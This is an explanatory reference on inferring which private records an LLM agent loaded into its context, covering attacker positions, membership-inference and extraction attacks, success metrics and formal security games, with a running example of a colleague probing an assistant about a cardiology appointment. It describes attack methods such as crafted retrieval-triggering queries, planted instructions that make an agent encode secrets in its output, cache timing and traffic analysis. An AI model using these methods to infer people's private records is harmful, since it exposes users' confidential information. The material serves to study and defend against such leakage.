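# Inferring which records an LLM agent loaded into its context: attacker models and formal security games

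## How private records enter an agent's context and who might try to infer them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text one short piece (a token) at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools, such as a mailbox, a browser or a file system, and run repeatedly so that the result of one action feeds into the next. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model's context is all the text and images it receives when it produces one answer or action.

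An agent that answers someone's email or books their travel needs private facts in its context, such as calendar entries and past conversations. The people and services it deals with receive its answers but don't see those facts. In a context inference attack, an attacker uses the wording of a reply, a choice, a delay or a pattern of encrypted traffic to estimate whether a particular private record was in the context. The attacker doesn't have to trick the agent into reciting the record. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put secret numbers in the contexts of eight commercial models and asked for them outright 160 times, and every model refused. A classifier trained on the models' answers to harmless requests still identified a one-digit secret with perfect accuracy on six of the eight.

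### How software assembles a context

The system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, and the descriptions of the available tools are parts of the context that stay the same from request to request. Many services also add demonstration examples, which are a few questions with worked answers. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) explains that these examples guide the model's output without changing the weights learned in training. The conversation so far usually comes next.

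The rest requires selection, because the available material far exceeds what a context can usefully hold. The usual method is top-k retrieval, which Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024), in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, describe step by step. Beforehand, the operator cuts documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on related matters lie close together. When a request arrives, the same embedding model converts it too, and the database returns the k nearest passages. A template then joins them to the request. In symbols,

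Response = G(C ∥ p),

where G is the language model, C the template filled with retrieved passages, p the request, and ∥ means "followed by". Anderson and colleagues stored 8,000 passages and set k to 4, so each answer drew on one passage in 2,000. The whole collection is the store, and each unit in it, whether a passage, a memory or a file entry, is a record.

Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, loads certain instruction files at the start and searches for others only when a task calls for them. The personal agent that Fairoze and colleagues tested received a file about its user in the system prompt, whatever the request. Tool results also accumulate in the context. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTell* that a browser agent carries what it read on one website to the next. Browsers restrict scripts from reading another site's protected data, but this restriction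 does not cover the agent's context. On long jobs, the software may replace old messages with a summary, so a private fact can remain in the context after its original wording is gone.

Whoever receives the output normally sees none of this selection, and even the account holder may see only part of it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, library files and connected email among the possible sources for a personalised answer. ChatGPT may show a list of sources below the answer, but the list may not include every factor, and it does not appear in conversations shared through a link.

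### A running example

Nadia manages projects and has a personal assistant, an LLM agent that handles her email. Its store holds six records:

1. Nadia prefers meetings before noon.
2. Cardiology appointment on Thursday at 14:00.
3. The budget draft goes to finance on Monday.
4. Her passport expires in March.
5. Her sister's birthday is on the 9th.
6. The lease on her flat ends in June.

Nadia's colleague Tom asks for an hour on Thursday or Friday. Retrieval with k = 2 loads records 1 and 2, and the assistant replies that Friday at ten would suit Nadia best. The reply contains nothing medical, but with record 1 and not record 2 in the context, the model might have offered Thursday morning just as readily. The reply is therefore slightly more probable when the appointment is in the context. Suppose Tom has heard a rumour about Nadia's heart. Record 2 is then his candidate record, the one whose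 presence he wants to determine, and "was record 2 in the context?" is his predicate, a yes-or-no question about the context. One reply gives him weak evidence, and twenty might give him more.

### Five positions for an attacker

Tom is only one kind of attacker. What an attacker can learn depends on what they are allowed to send and on the observation channel, which is everything they can see that may vary with the context.

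| Position | Sees | May send |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow user of a shared service | Answers to their own requests | Requests, within the service's limits |
| Correspondent of the agent | Replies and visible actions, such as a calendar invitation | Ordinary messages |
| Website operator | The site's own access log, including the options the agent picked | Web pages |
| Tenant of the same hardware or cache | Timing and usage figures for their own requests | Requests that begin with guessed text |
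| Network observer | Times, sizes and directions of encrypted packets, sometimes addresses | Nothing |

In *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) study an attacker who is a fellow user of the service. The service answers questions about a text, and for each query it retrieves similar demonstration examples from a private pool. The user supplies the text and the question and can cap the length of the answer, but cannot see the examples. A co-worker of Nadia's would be in this position if her company ran one assistant with a store shared by the whole team.

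Tom is a correspondent. He needs no account or technical skill to contact the assistant, because its job is to deal with people like him. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) allows this attacker a limited series of ordinary task requests and forbids any request for the agent's memory or profile. The attacker also does not know which model runs the agent.

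A website operator can infer private information from an agent's clicks. In an example from Shahriar and colleagues, an agent reads on one site that its user belongs to a trade union, then registers the user for an event on another site. The event page offers a union route and a general route, and either completes the registration. If the agent takes the union route, the operator's log records that choice. Nadia's assistant could make the same mistake by choosing the clinic option on a taxi site that lists clinic trips separately.

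Many prompts begin with the same text, so a service saves the intermediate results for that beginning and reuses them, which makes the first token of the answer arrive sooner. A tenant can therefore send a guessed beginning and time the response to infer whether another user has sent it. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that an audit found caches shared between users on 7 of 17 commercial services, and that providers then limited sharing to a single account. This reduces the number of possible attackers, but people who use the same account can still share a cache. A reseller's customers may all use one account, and a thief with a stolen key uses the owner's.

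A network observer, such as an internet provider, cannot read or alter anything. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, restrict this attacker to packet times, sizes and directions. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, also let the attacker see the addresses an agent visits, and a research agent visits 70 to 140 domains. The attacks in both studies target broader information than a single record: the kind of task, the gist of a prompt or traits of the user. An observer of Nadia's traffic might learn that her assistant is handling email long before learning anything about a cardiologist.

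### Levels of access, and passive and active attackers

*MRMMIA* (Chen, Pang and Wang, 2026), a study of attacks on the memory of chat agents, distinguishes three levels of access. A black-box attacker sees only the agent's outputs, as an ordinary user does. A grey-box attacker also sees the probabilities the model assigned to its output tokens, which a developer building on the model's programming interface may be able to obtain. A white-box attacker also sees internal state such as the retrieved records, as an engineer with debugging logs would. Because a white-box attacker can read which records the agent loaded, results at that level are of little use for judging someone like Tom. The scale does not cover timing and packet sizes. A network observer sees these but has less than black-box access, since encryption hides even the reply.

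Attackers can also be passive or active. A passive attacker reads signals in the agent's ordinary behaviour, while an active attacker shapes inputs to create or strengthen a signal. In Fairoze and colleagues' study, the passive attacker trains a classifier on replies to routine requests, and the active attacker plants instructions that make the agent encode a secret in an agreed feature of its output. An active attack may not look hostile. The attacker in Li and colleagues' study sends only requests that any collaborator might send, but chooses each one so that the reply will differ depending on which guess about the user is correct.

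### From training data to context

Research on inferring whether a dataset includes a particular person's data predates large language models. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed that they could detect a known person's DNA in a mixture even when it made up less than 0.1% of the total. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied how an attacker with a record and black-box access to a model could infer whether the record was in the model's training data. They built "shadow models" that imitated the target, using training data they knew, and then used the shadow models to train a classifier to distinguish a model's behaviour on records it was trained on from its behaviour on new ones. Against models that Google's and Amazon's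 services had trained on retail transactions, the median accuracy was 94% and 74% respectively. Revealing that a record was in the training data can itself be harmful, because a patient whose file helped to train a model for a particular disease probably has that disease.

Researchers later asked the same question about data in the prompt. *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (2024) keeps the model's weights frozen and tests whether a data point is in the prompt, assuming an attacker who sees output probabilities. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* assumes an attacker who sees only the generated text. Anderson and colleagues targeted a retrieval database instead, and Chen and colleagues targeted an agent's memory.

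Training data is the same for everyone who queries a model, but a context changes with each request, so Tom's question is about one reply and the true answer may differ the next day. A record can also be in the store without being loaded, or be loaded without affecting the reply. Kulkarni and colleagues expect the context to be an easier target than training data, because the model has just processed it, while attacks on the training data of large pretrained models can do little better than guessing. The attacker's request also helps determine which records the software loads. If a service drew its k examples at random from a pool of N, a given record would appear with probability k/N, which is tiny for a large pool. With nearest-neighbour retrieval, the service tends to load records that resemble the request.

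Chen and colleagues note that records in an agent's memory are short, overlap with one another and often repeat what the model already knows, so a correct answer may come from a neighbouring record or from general knowledge rather than from the record in question.

### Measuring an attack's success

Suppose Tom tests a method on a copy of the assistant that he controls. He collects 100 replies written with record 2 in the context and 100 written without it. The method scores each reply, and he flags a reply as "record 2 loaded" when its score passes a threshold.

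| Threshold | Loaded, flagged | Loaded, missed | Not loaded, flagged | Not loaded, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Strict | 12 | 88 | 1 | 99 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true cases that the attack flags: 60% at the lenient threshold, 12% at the strict one. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of false cases that it flags, 20% and 1%. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, defined an attacker's advantage as

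advantage = TPR − FPR = 2 × Pr(correct guess) − 1,

where the second form assumes that true and false cases are equally common. Zero is guessing and one is certainty. At the lenient threshold Tom is right 140 times out of 200, so his advantage is 0.40. At the strict threshold it is 0.11.

Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Drawing the curve as straight lines through the points for Tom's two thresholds gives an AUC of about 0.71.

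Average accuracy can be misleading. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first endangers anyone. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a low, fixed false positive rate (FPR). At a 1% FPR, Tom's method finds 12% of true cases.

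The two measures also differ in real results. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests on agent memory, an attack they adapted from earlier work on retrieval databases had an AUC of 0.97 but a TPR of 0% at 1% FPR. This can happen when more than 1% of false cases receive the top score, because any threshold that flags a true case then flags those false cases too. Their own attack had only a slightly higher AUC, 0.99, but found 72% of true cases at the same FPR.

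Neither rate gives the chance that a flagged reply really did draw on the record. That chance, the precision, also depends on p, the share of cases in which the record is loaded. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, use the formula

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

to argue that attacks on training data are a weaker threat than their headline scores suggest, and they ask for a precision of at least 95%. With p at 10%, Tom's lenient threshold yields 25% and his strict one 57%. If each of Nadia's six records were equally likely to be among the two loaded, p would be one third and the strict threshold would yield 86%. For a random passage in a store of 8,000 with four loaded, it would yield less than 1%. Tom, who knows that his email asked about a Thursday, starts from far better odds than that.

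## Stored, retrieved, loaded or used: the different facts an attacker can infer

Tom's odds are good partly because his own email triggered the search that loaded record 2. If he works out from the replies that the appointment was in the context, he has learned something about an exchange he started, but he may have learned nothing about what the assistant loads when Nadia writes to her landlord. Published attacks test different facts about a record, and a score for one fact can be badly misleading about another.

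### Five facts about a record

Let M be the store, q a request, Sel(q, M) the set of records the software selects for that request, c the context it builds, and o the output. For a record r:

| Fact | Condition | Record 2 and Tom's email |
|---|---|---|
| Store membership | r ∈ M | Nadia's store holds the appointment |
| Selection | r ∈ Sel(q, M) | Retrieval picks it for Tom's email |
| Context inclusion | r is part of c when the model produces o | The model receives it together with the email |
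| Influence | Removing r from c changes the probabilities of the possible outputs | The assistant becomes less likely to offer Thursday |
| Value | What r states | Cardiology, Thursday, 14:00 |

If retrieval is the only way into the context, then

influence ⇒ context inclusion ⇒ selection ⇒ store membership.

A record must be in the context before anyone can remove it, the software loads only records it has selected, and it selects only from the store. None of these implications holds in reverse. Nadia's store holds her sister's birthday, but retrieval does not select it for Tom's email. The software may select a record and then leave it out of the context to stay within a size limit. A retrieved record can be in the context without changing the response, as Li and colleagues point out.

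A real agent's context can contain information that its store does not. Nadia might type the appointment into the conversation without saving it to the store, or delete record 2 after the assistant has loaded it. Proof of inclusion in the context is therefore strong but not quite conclusive evidence of store membership.

Influence concerns probabilities, so a single reply cannot establish it. It also depends on what replaces the record in the comparison. If record 2 had never been in the store, retrieval with k = 2 would have returned something else in its place, perhaps the budget draft, and that replacement might have changed the reply. The definition in the table avoids this by removing the record without replacing it. An experimenter who deletes a record from the store and reruns the agent measures the combined effect of losing the record and adding its replacement.

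An attacker may know that a record is in the context but not its value, or know the value but not whether the record is in the context. Fairoze and colleagues tested both situations. In their experiments with secret numbers, the number was always in the context and the classifier had to find its value. In an experiment with user memories, the classifier was trained on a particular memory and had to decide whether the context included it. They chose inclusion for the second experiment because it "isolates influence from disclosure". If a classifier that sees only the output can tell better than chance whether a memory was present, and the contexts do not differ systematically in any other way, the memory must have affected the output, even if nobody could read the memory in it. A classifier's failure is much weaker evidence that the memory had no effect, because the classifier may have been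 too weak to detect one.

### Asking about a record usually loads it

Suppose one of Nadia's co-workers asks an assistant about a record to find out whether it is in the assistant's store, which the whole team shares.

1. The question has to mention what the record is about, or the answer will carry little information about it.
2. The embedding model therefore places the question close to the record.
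3. If the store holds the record, retrieval will probably select it. If the store does not hold it, retrieval cannot.
4. The answers in the two cases tend to differ, and the difference tells the co-worker whether the record is in the store.

Anderson and colleagues checked what their attack questions retrieved, and their measurements support the third step. When the database held the passage a question asked about, the question retrieved that exact passage about 95% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset and the wording. Of 2,000 questions about passages the database did not hold, at most one produced a match.

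*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack built around this effect. Each query opens with a short summary of the target document, to bring the document into the context, and then asks a yes-or-no question that is hard to answer without it. The study compared this attack with three older ones on three document collections and two retrievers. When the target was in the database, between 93% and 100% of the new attack's queries retrieved it, even when the service paraphrased each query before searching.

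Store membership and context inclusion therefore nearly coincide for the attacker's own question, but they can differ greatly for anyone else's request. In Anderson and colleagues' system, a passage in the store has, on average, only about a one in 2,000 chance of being in the context of an unrelated request, compared with zero for a passage outside the store.

One exception is a file that the agent loads with every request, since everything in it is in every context. If the co-worker's question arrives in a long session that already contains material from Nadia's task, a record revealed in the answer could have been loaded for either the earlier task or the question. Asking more questions of the same kind won't show which. To learn what the agent loaded for Nadia's task, an attacker needs to observe something that task produced, such as an email, a click or a delay.

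Tom's email does not mention cardiology, but its question about Thursday was enough to load record 2. The assistant's replies to him can therefore give him evidence about the store as well as his own exchange. He can't tell from them whether the appointment was also in the context when the assistant wrote to the landlord.

### Whether the distinction matters in practice

Tom might object that these distinctions don't matter to him, because he wants to know whether Nadia sees a cardiologist. If the record is in her store, she probably does, and which stage of the software leaked it makes no difference to either of them.

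For Tom's purpose the objection is right. Inclusion matters to him only as a route to the value of the record.

An attacker who already knows that a record exists can still learn something from whether it was loaded. Retrieval selects records that resemble the request, so a record's inclusion gives information about the request. Suppose Nadia has told Tom that her lease ends in June. If Tom discovered that her assistant had loaded the lease while drafting her reply about a post abroad, he would have reason to think she was considering a move. Similarly, an insurer's customers may all know that it keeps their medical declarations, but not whether its agent had a declaration in its context when it quoted a price for home insurance. A customer might care a good deal about that.

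Fairoze and colleagues appeal to contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting where someone shared it. In their view, a memory that shaped an unrelated piece of writing has already left its proper setting, "whether or not an adversary can read its contents".

The distinction also affects the choice of defence. An operator could make the assistant refuse every question about its memory. This would hamper the co-worker but not Tom, who never asks about memory and would still get replies that avoid Thursday. The operator could instead stop the software from selecting medical records for emails from colleagues. That would protect Nadia from Tom but not from a co-worker who can query the store through another route.

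### When a candidate counts as a member

The definitions above treat a record as a fixed piece of text. An attacker may have only a rough idea of its wording, and the agent's software may have rewritten it. Chen and colleagues therefore make the membership rule explicit. A rule takes a candidate statement x and a store M, and returns 1 if x counts as a member and 0 if it does not. They define two:

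R_exact(x, M) = 1 if some record m in M is identical to x, otherwise 0

R_equiv(x, M) = 1 if some record m in M has the same meaning as x, otherwise 0

Anything that passes the exact rule also passes the semantic-equivalence rule. Chen and colleagues mostly use the exact rule because it gives every test case an indisputable label. However, it assumes the attacker already has the record word for word. When they gave the attacker a paraphrase instead, their attack became less accurate but still worked.

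The candidate "Nadia has a heart appointment at 2 p.m. on Thursday" fails the exact rule but passes the equivalence rule. Tom's actual suspicion, "Nadia is seeing a cardiologist", fails both. Record 2 supports that statement but contains more information, so the two are not equivalent. A rule that covered Tom's suspicion would have to be based on whether the store implies the candidate, and whoever defined it would have to decide how much reasoning to allow.

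Sometimes an attacker cannot observe whether a record is a member, even when the rules are clear. If Nadia's store contained "Vienna is the capital of Austria", that sentence would be a member under both rules, but the model would answer a question about it the same way without the record. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports false positives in which the model correctly answered questions about absent documents, either from its own knowledge or because retrieval had found a similar document. When the absent and retrieved documents were already highly similar, the membership score rose with further similarity.

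Several memories together can also imply a statement that none of them contains. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent's memories record that the user applied for an Eternity credit card, that the card's app lets her check her balance, and that the app sends out promotions every week. The candidate says that she uses the app to check her account *and to receive promotions*. It is not a member under either rule, but the agent answered a question about her use of the app as if it were. When asked what supported its answer, the agent said only that she "likely" received promotions there. This hedge helps an attacker who wants to know which statements are in the store, but the inference, if correct, still reveals something about the user.

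When software merges records into a summary, the formal rules can exclude a record that the summary still captures. Suppose the software replaces records 2 and 4 with "Nadia has a cardiology appointment on Thursday at 14:00 and a passport that expires in March". Record 2 is no longer a member under the exact rule. It also fails the equivalence rule, because the merged record contains more information. But Chen and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as deciding whether a memory unit "fully captured" the candidate, and the merged record does capture record 2. For summaries, testing whether one record implies the candidate would fit that goal better than testing for equivalence.

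A learned user profile may contain no sentences. Li and colleagues describe a system that compresses vectors for 50 past events into 16 vectors, which the model receives in place of the history. The exact rule finds no match in these vectors, and the equivalence rule can't be applied because nobody can read a meaning off a list of numbers. The appointment could still affect what the agent does. Because the context contains no record to remove, an experimenter would have to test for this by comparing a profile learned with the appointment to one learned without it. Li and colleagues therefore ask whether an attacker can recover a true claim about the user from the agent's choices. They also cite a test in which reducing memories to key facts cut the verbatim extraction of planted random strings by 64% to 76%, while the agent kept nearly all the information it needed for personalisation.

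The last hard case is a loaded record that has no effect on the replies. Suppose Tom asks for a slot in December, retrieval loads the Thursday appointment anyway, and every possible reply is exactly as probable as it would have been without it. Any method Tom applies to the replies will then flag cases where the record was loaded at the same rate as cases where it wasn't, so its advantage is zero however many replies he collects. He might still detect the record from the response time, because a longer context can take longer to process. An analysis therefore has to judge influence separately for each observation channel.

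### Internal exposure and external leakage

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, measured how much of what an agent selects reaches an attacker. Their framework, CIPL (Channel Inversion for Privacy Leakage), describes an agent as a series of stages:

source → selection → assembly → execution → observation.

Selection takes records from the store (the source), assembly puts them into the context, and execution produces a result. The observation is the part of that result the attacker can see. For the j-th attack query, internal exposure concerns U_j, the set of records selected, and external leakage concerns V_j, the set that can be recovered from the observation. The study reports how often V_j contained at least one record and how often it contained every record in U_j.

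The researchers sent 30 queries to each system, with five repetitions, and ran each system on five commercial models. Two systems were agents, one for health records and one for online shopping, each with a memory of 200 records. The third answered questions from five documents, selecting two each time. The fourth was a tool-using agent, also with five private items, that could leak them in the arguments it sent to a tool or by repeating the tool's result. The prompts explicitly asked for the private material. Each cell gives the percentage of queries that leaked at least one record, then the percentage that leaked every selected record.

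| Model | Memory (both agents) | Documents | Tool arguments | Repeated tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 100 / 100 | 95 / 21 | 28 / 26 | 37 / 36 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 20 | 27 / 27 | 37 / 37 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 100 / 100 | 80 / 0 | 31 / 31 | 40 / 40 |
| DeepSeek | 100 / 100 | 80 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 |
| GPT-4o | 100 / 100 | 80 / 0 | 99 / 49 | 100 / 100 |

The memory agents disclosed every record they selected, but across all 30 queries they selected only 55 and 57 different records out of 200. Nearly three quarters of the records in each store never entered a context, so no attack on those contexts could have reached them.

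Document leaks were usually partial. When the number of documents selected rose from two to four, every query to MiniMax-M2.5 leaked something, but the share that leaked everything fell to 6%. That share fell partly because a complete leak now had to include four documents instead of two. For tools, leakage depended more on the model than on the route. DeepSeek leaked on every query, and the MiniMax models leaked on roughly a third.

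When Huang and colleagues removed the explicit requests for disclosure from the tool prompts, the share of queries with any leak fell to 7% or less, and to zero in five of the ten combinations of model and route. The private items may still have influenced those runs, because they count a leak only when they can recover an item from the output. By that measure, the models that Fairoze and colleagues tested leaked nothing, although a classifier could identify their secrets. Exact matching can miss even plain disclosure. Huang and colleagues read 200 outputs by hand and found usable private information in 100, including 12 in which exact matching had found nothing.

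The document and tool systems were small lab setups with five items each, so their percentages are a poor guide to deployed products. The distinction between exposure and leakage does not depend on those percentages.

### Inference and extraction

Most of the leaks Huang and colleagues measured are extraction, in which the attacker makes the agent output the record, whereas inference doesn't require the agent to output it.

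Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, introduced an extraction attack called MEXTRA. They tested it on a health-records agent and a shopping agent, each with 200 past queries in memory. With 30 prompts, they caused the health-records agent to retrieve 55 of its stored queries and extracted 50 of those. The shopping agent retrieved 27, of which they extracted 26.

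*SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that aims to recover a value the attacker does not know, such as a bank account number. The model outputs an altered form of the value, and the attacker works back from it to a list of possible originals. The attack counts as a success if the list has at most 20 entries and includes the right one. Within five attempts, it succeeded for 80% of the values on Claude Opus 4.6 and 94% on GPT-5.4.

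Successful extraction usually reveals several facts at once. If an agent states an account number that it could hardly have guessed, the attacker learns both the number and that it was in the agent's context. Inference may answer only one yes-or-no question, with some chance of error, but a filter that searches replies for private text will not catch it.

Repeated inference can still recover a value. Fairoze and colleagues note that inferring an attribute with m possible values reduces to inferring log₂ m yes-or-no predicates, rounded up. If Nadia's appointment could begin at any of eight hours, three predicates would identify the hour. A nine-digit number takes 30, but if each answer were independently right 95% of the time, all 30 would be right only about 21% of the time. The reduction also needs a finite list of possible values, so it does not extend to free text whose possible contents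 the attacker cannot list.

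## Security games: defining when an attacker has inferred a record

Anyone who claims that Tom is right 95% of the time has to say which situations count, what Tom may send and what he knows beforehand. A security game specifies these details by defining an exact experiment. A program called the challenger sets up the system and hides one fact, often the result of a coin flip. The attacker interacts with the system under stated rules and then guesses the fact. Success is the probability of a correct guess over many runs.

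In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) recall why cryptographers adopted security games. Early designers defended their algorithms with informal arguments, and people trusted an algorithm until somebody broke it. With a game, a designer can make a claim about every attacker with certain powers, including attackers nobody has thought of. The designer then tries to prove that if an attacker can win noticeably more often than by guessing, that attacker can also solve a well-studied mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

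Researchers who study language models mostly use games for measurement. They run the game with one particular attacker, whose score estimates a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve.

### The membership game for training data

Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, collected the games that researchers had used to define attacks on training data. For membership inference alone, they found versions whose small differences could change the results substantially. Their basic version comes from Yeom and colleagues:

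1. The challenger draws a training set S of n records from a distribution D.
2. It flips a fair coin.
3. On heads it picks a record z from S. On tails it draws a new z from D.
4. It trains a model on S.
5. The attacker receives the model, z, the training algorithm, D and n, and guesses the coin.

With a fair coin, Yeom and colleagues' formula for advantage applies. For other cases Salem and colleagues give a more general one,

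advantage = (Pr(correct guess) − G) / (1 − G),

where G is the success rate of someone who uses only prior knowledge. If Nadia's assistant loads two of her six records and each is equally likely, a person who always answers "not loaded" is right two thirds of the time. An attacker who is right 80% of the time then has an advantage of 0.4. With uneven odds this figure can differ from TPR − FPR, so a comparison between studies has to use the same formula for both.

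In step 3, the new record might by chance already be in S. Some published games exclude such cases, but Salem and colleagues explain how this can spoil the experiment. Suppose half of all draws from D produce the same common record. Almost every training set contains it, so a challenger who avoids members almost never presents it on tails. An attacker who answers "member" whenever z is the common record gets an advantage of nearly one half without looking at the model. A test on an agent would have the same fault if the loaded candidates were mostly appointments and the unloaded ones mostly birthdays.

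The result also depends on who picks z. A random choice measures the average risk, a fixed choice measures the risk for one record, and a choice by the attacker measures the worst case, including unusual records that are much easier to detect. In the most demanding game that Salem and colleagues describe, the attacker chooses two candidates and every other record in the training set. The challenger trains on those other records plus one of the candidates, and the attacker guesses which candidate was used. This game corresponds to differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. In a milder form, called strong membership inference, the attacker knows all these records but doesn't choose them.

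Any attack on the basic game also works in the most demanding one, with the same advantage. A system that resists attacks in the most demanding game therefore resists them in the basic one too, but Salem and colleagues prove that the converse is false. They do not recommend a single game for all purposes, because the game has to match the attacker the operator is worried about.

### A game for contexts

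Fairoze and colleagues moved the hidden fact from the training data to the context. Their predicate inference game uses a distribution **M** over models, a distribution **C** over contexts, a set P of permitted prompts and a predicate φ that maps each context to 0 or 1.

1. The challenger draws a model M from **M** and, independently, a context c from **C**.
2. For k rounds, the attacker picks a prompt from P, and the challenger runs M on that prompt and c and returns the reply.
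3. The attacker outputs a guess b′, which is 0 or 1.
4. The attacker wins if b′ = φ(c).

Drawing the model at random represents the attacker's uncertainty about which version a service runs. If the attacker knows the version, **M** contains only that model. The set P can range from a single request for a story to every possible prompt, so an experimenter can measure how much an attacker gains from being free to choose the prompt.

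The attacker has black-box access and knows **C** but not the particular c. Before the game starts, it may study the public model with as many queries as its resources allow. Only the model's provider sees those queries, and they do not count towards k.

The predicate φᵢ(c) is 1 if record i was loaded into context c, and 0 otherwise. Fairoze and colleagues used it in their test with user memories, where each context held a random selection from one user's profile.

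The challenger fixes c before the attacker sends anything, and no prompt can change it. This models an agent that loads the same user file with every request, but it fits Nadia's assistant poorly because retrieval chooses new records for each email. A version for her assistant would fix the store and build a separate context cᵢ for each prompt pᵢ. The predicate would then have to specify which request it refers to, for example "was record 2 in the context of the third reply?"

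In contrast, Chen and colleagues ask their attacker to decide whether a record was in the store. If record 2 was in the store but was not retrieved, "yes" is correct under their definition and wrong under φ₂.

### Running the agent with and without the record

When the challenger draws the whole context at random, the effects of the other records mix with those of the candidate. The challenger can isolate a single record by holding everything else constant. The following game, constructed for this reference, adapts the strong membership game from training data to contexts. It has a candidate record r, a filler r′ to replace it, the rest of the context c₀, and a function Obs that returns what the attacker can observe of a run.

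1. The challenger flips a fair coin b.
2. If b = 1, it builds the context from c₀ and r. If b = 0, it uses c₀ and r′.
3. For k rounds, the attacker sends a permitted request. The challenger runs the agent on it with fresh randomness and no memory of earlier rounds, and returns Obs of that run.
4. The attacker, who knows r, r′ and c₀, guesses b.

Advantage is again TPR − FPR, which here means Pr(b′ = 1 | b = 1) − Pr(b′ = 1 | b = 0).

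If the filler is empty, the game compares the context with the record to the context without it. An attacker can then have a positive advantage only if the record influences what Obs reveals for some permitted request. Training games sometimes use an empty filler too. Salem and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, because training sets are large and models don't reveal the size of their training sets. A context that holds two retrieved records is much smaller, and removing one might noticeably shorten the processing time. An attacker who sees timing could then win without learning anything about what the record says. A filler of the same length prevents this, but it also hides a real leak if the attacker can measure time in practice.

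The choice of r matters as much as it does for training data. Suppose the best attacker has an advantage of 0.6 for Nadia's cardiology appointment and zero for her other five records, which are unrelated to the request. The average advantage across the six records is 0.1, which seems low but obscures the much higher risk to the appointment.

### The best possible attacker

If the attacker knows how likely each observation is with and without the record, the best strategy follows from a short calculation. Let P₁(o) be the probability of observation o when the record is loaded and P₀(o) the probability when it is not. A strategy amounts to a set A of observations for which the attacker answers "loaded". Its TPR is the total of P₁ over A and its FPR is the total of P₀ over A, so

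advantage = the sum over o in A of [P₁(o) − P₀(o)].

Each observation o in A adds P₁(o) − P₀(o) to the advantage, regardless of what else is in A. The best A therefore includes the observations with P₁(o) > P₀(o) and excludes those with P₁(o) < P₀(o), so the attacker answers "loaded" when the likelihood ratio P₁(o)/P₀(o) is above 1. Randomising can't help, because a randomised strategy only averages over fixed ones. The highest possible advantage is half the sum of |P₁(o) − P₀(o)| over all observations, which is called the total variation distance.

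If the record is loaded with probability p instead of one half, the attacker guesses correctly most often by comparing the ratio with (1 − p)/p. An attacker who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule finds more true cases at the same FPR.

The attacker in Fairoze et al. applies this rule with estimated probabilities. Before the game, it builds contexts for which it knows the predicate's value, collects the replies, and fits a distribution of replies for each value. Complete replies rarely repeat, so in practice a trained classifier has to estimate the probabilities. During the game, the attacker multiplies the probabilities of the k replies under each value and picks the value with the larger product.

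Suppose Nadia's assistant mentions Friday first in 50% of its replies to one request when record 2 is loaded, and in 30% when it is not. If Tom sees one reply, his best rule is to answer "loaded" if it mentions Friday first. His TPR is 0.5 and his FPR is 0.3, so his advantage is 0.20.

Now suppose he gets 25 independent replies and Friday comes first in x of them. The likelihood ratio is

(0.5/0.3)ˣ × (0.5/0.7)²⁵⁻ˣ.

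This is about 0.46 for x = 9 and 1.06 for x = 10, so Tom should answer "loaded" when the count is ten or more. The count reaches ten 88.5% of the time with the record loaded and 18.9% of the time without it, so his advantage is about 0.70.

| Replies | Answer "loaded" at | TPR | FPR | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or more | 50% | 30% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2 or more | 81% | 47% | 0.34 |
| 10 | 4 or more | 83% | 35% | 0.48 |
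| 25 | 10 or more | 89% | 19% | 0.70 |
| 50 | 20 or more | 94% | 8% | 0.86 |

Tom would need a stricter rule to make a reliable accusation. If he waits for 14 of the 25 replies, his false positive rate falls to 0.6%, but he finds only 34.5% of the true cases.

### When replies are not independent

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the replies are independent of each other given the attacker's assumed value for the predicate. Replies within one conversation usually are not independent, because each becomes part of the context for the next. If the service always picks the most probable token, sending the same request 25 times may produce the same reply 25 times.

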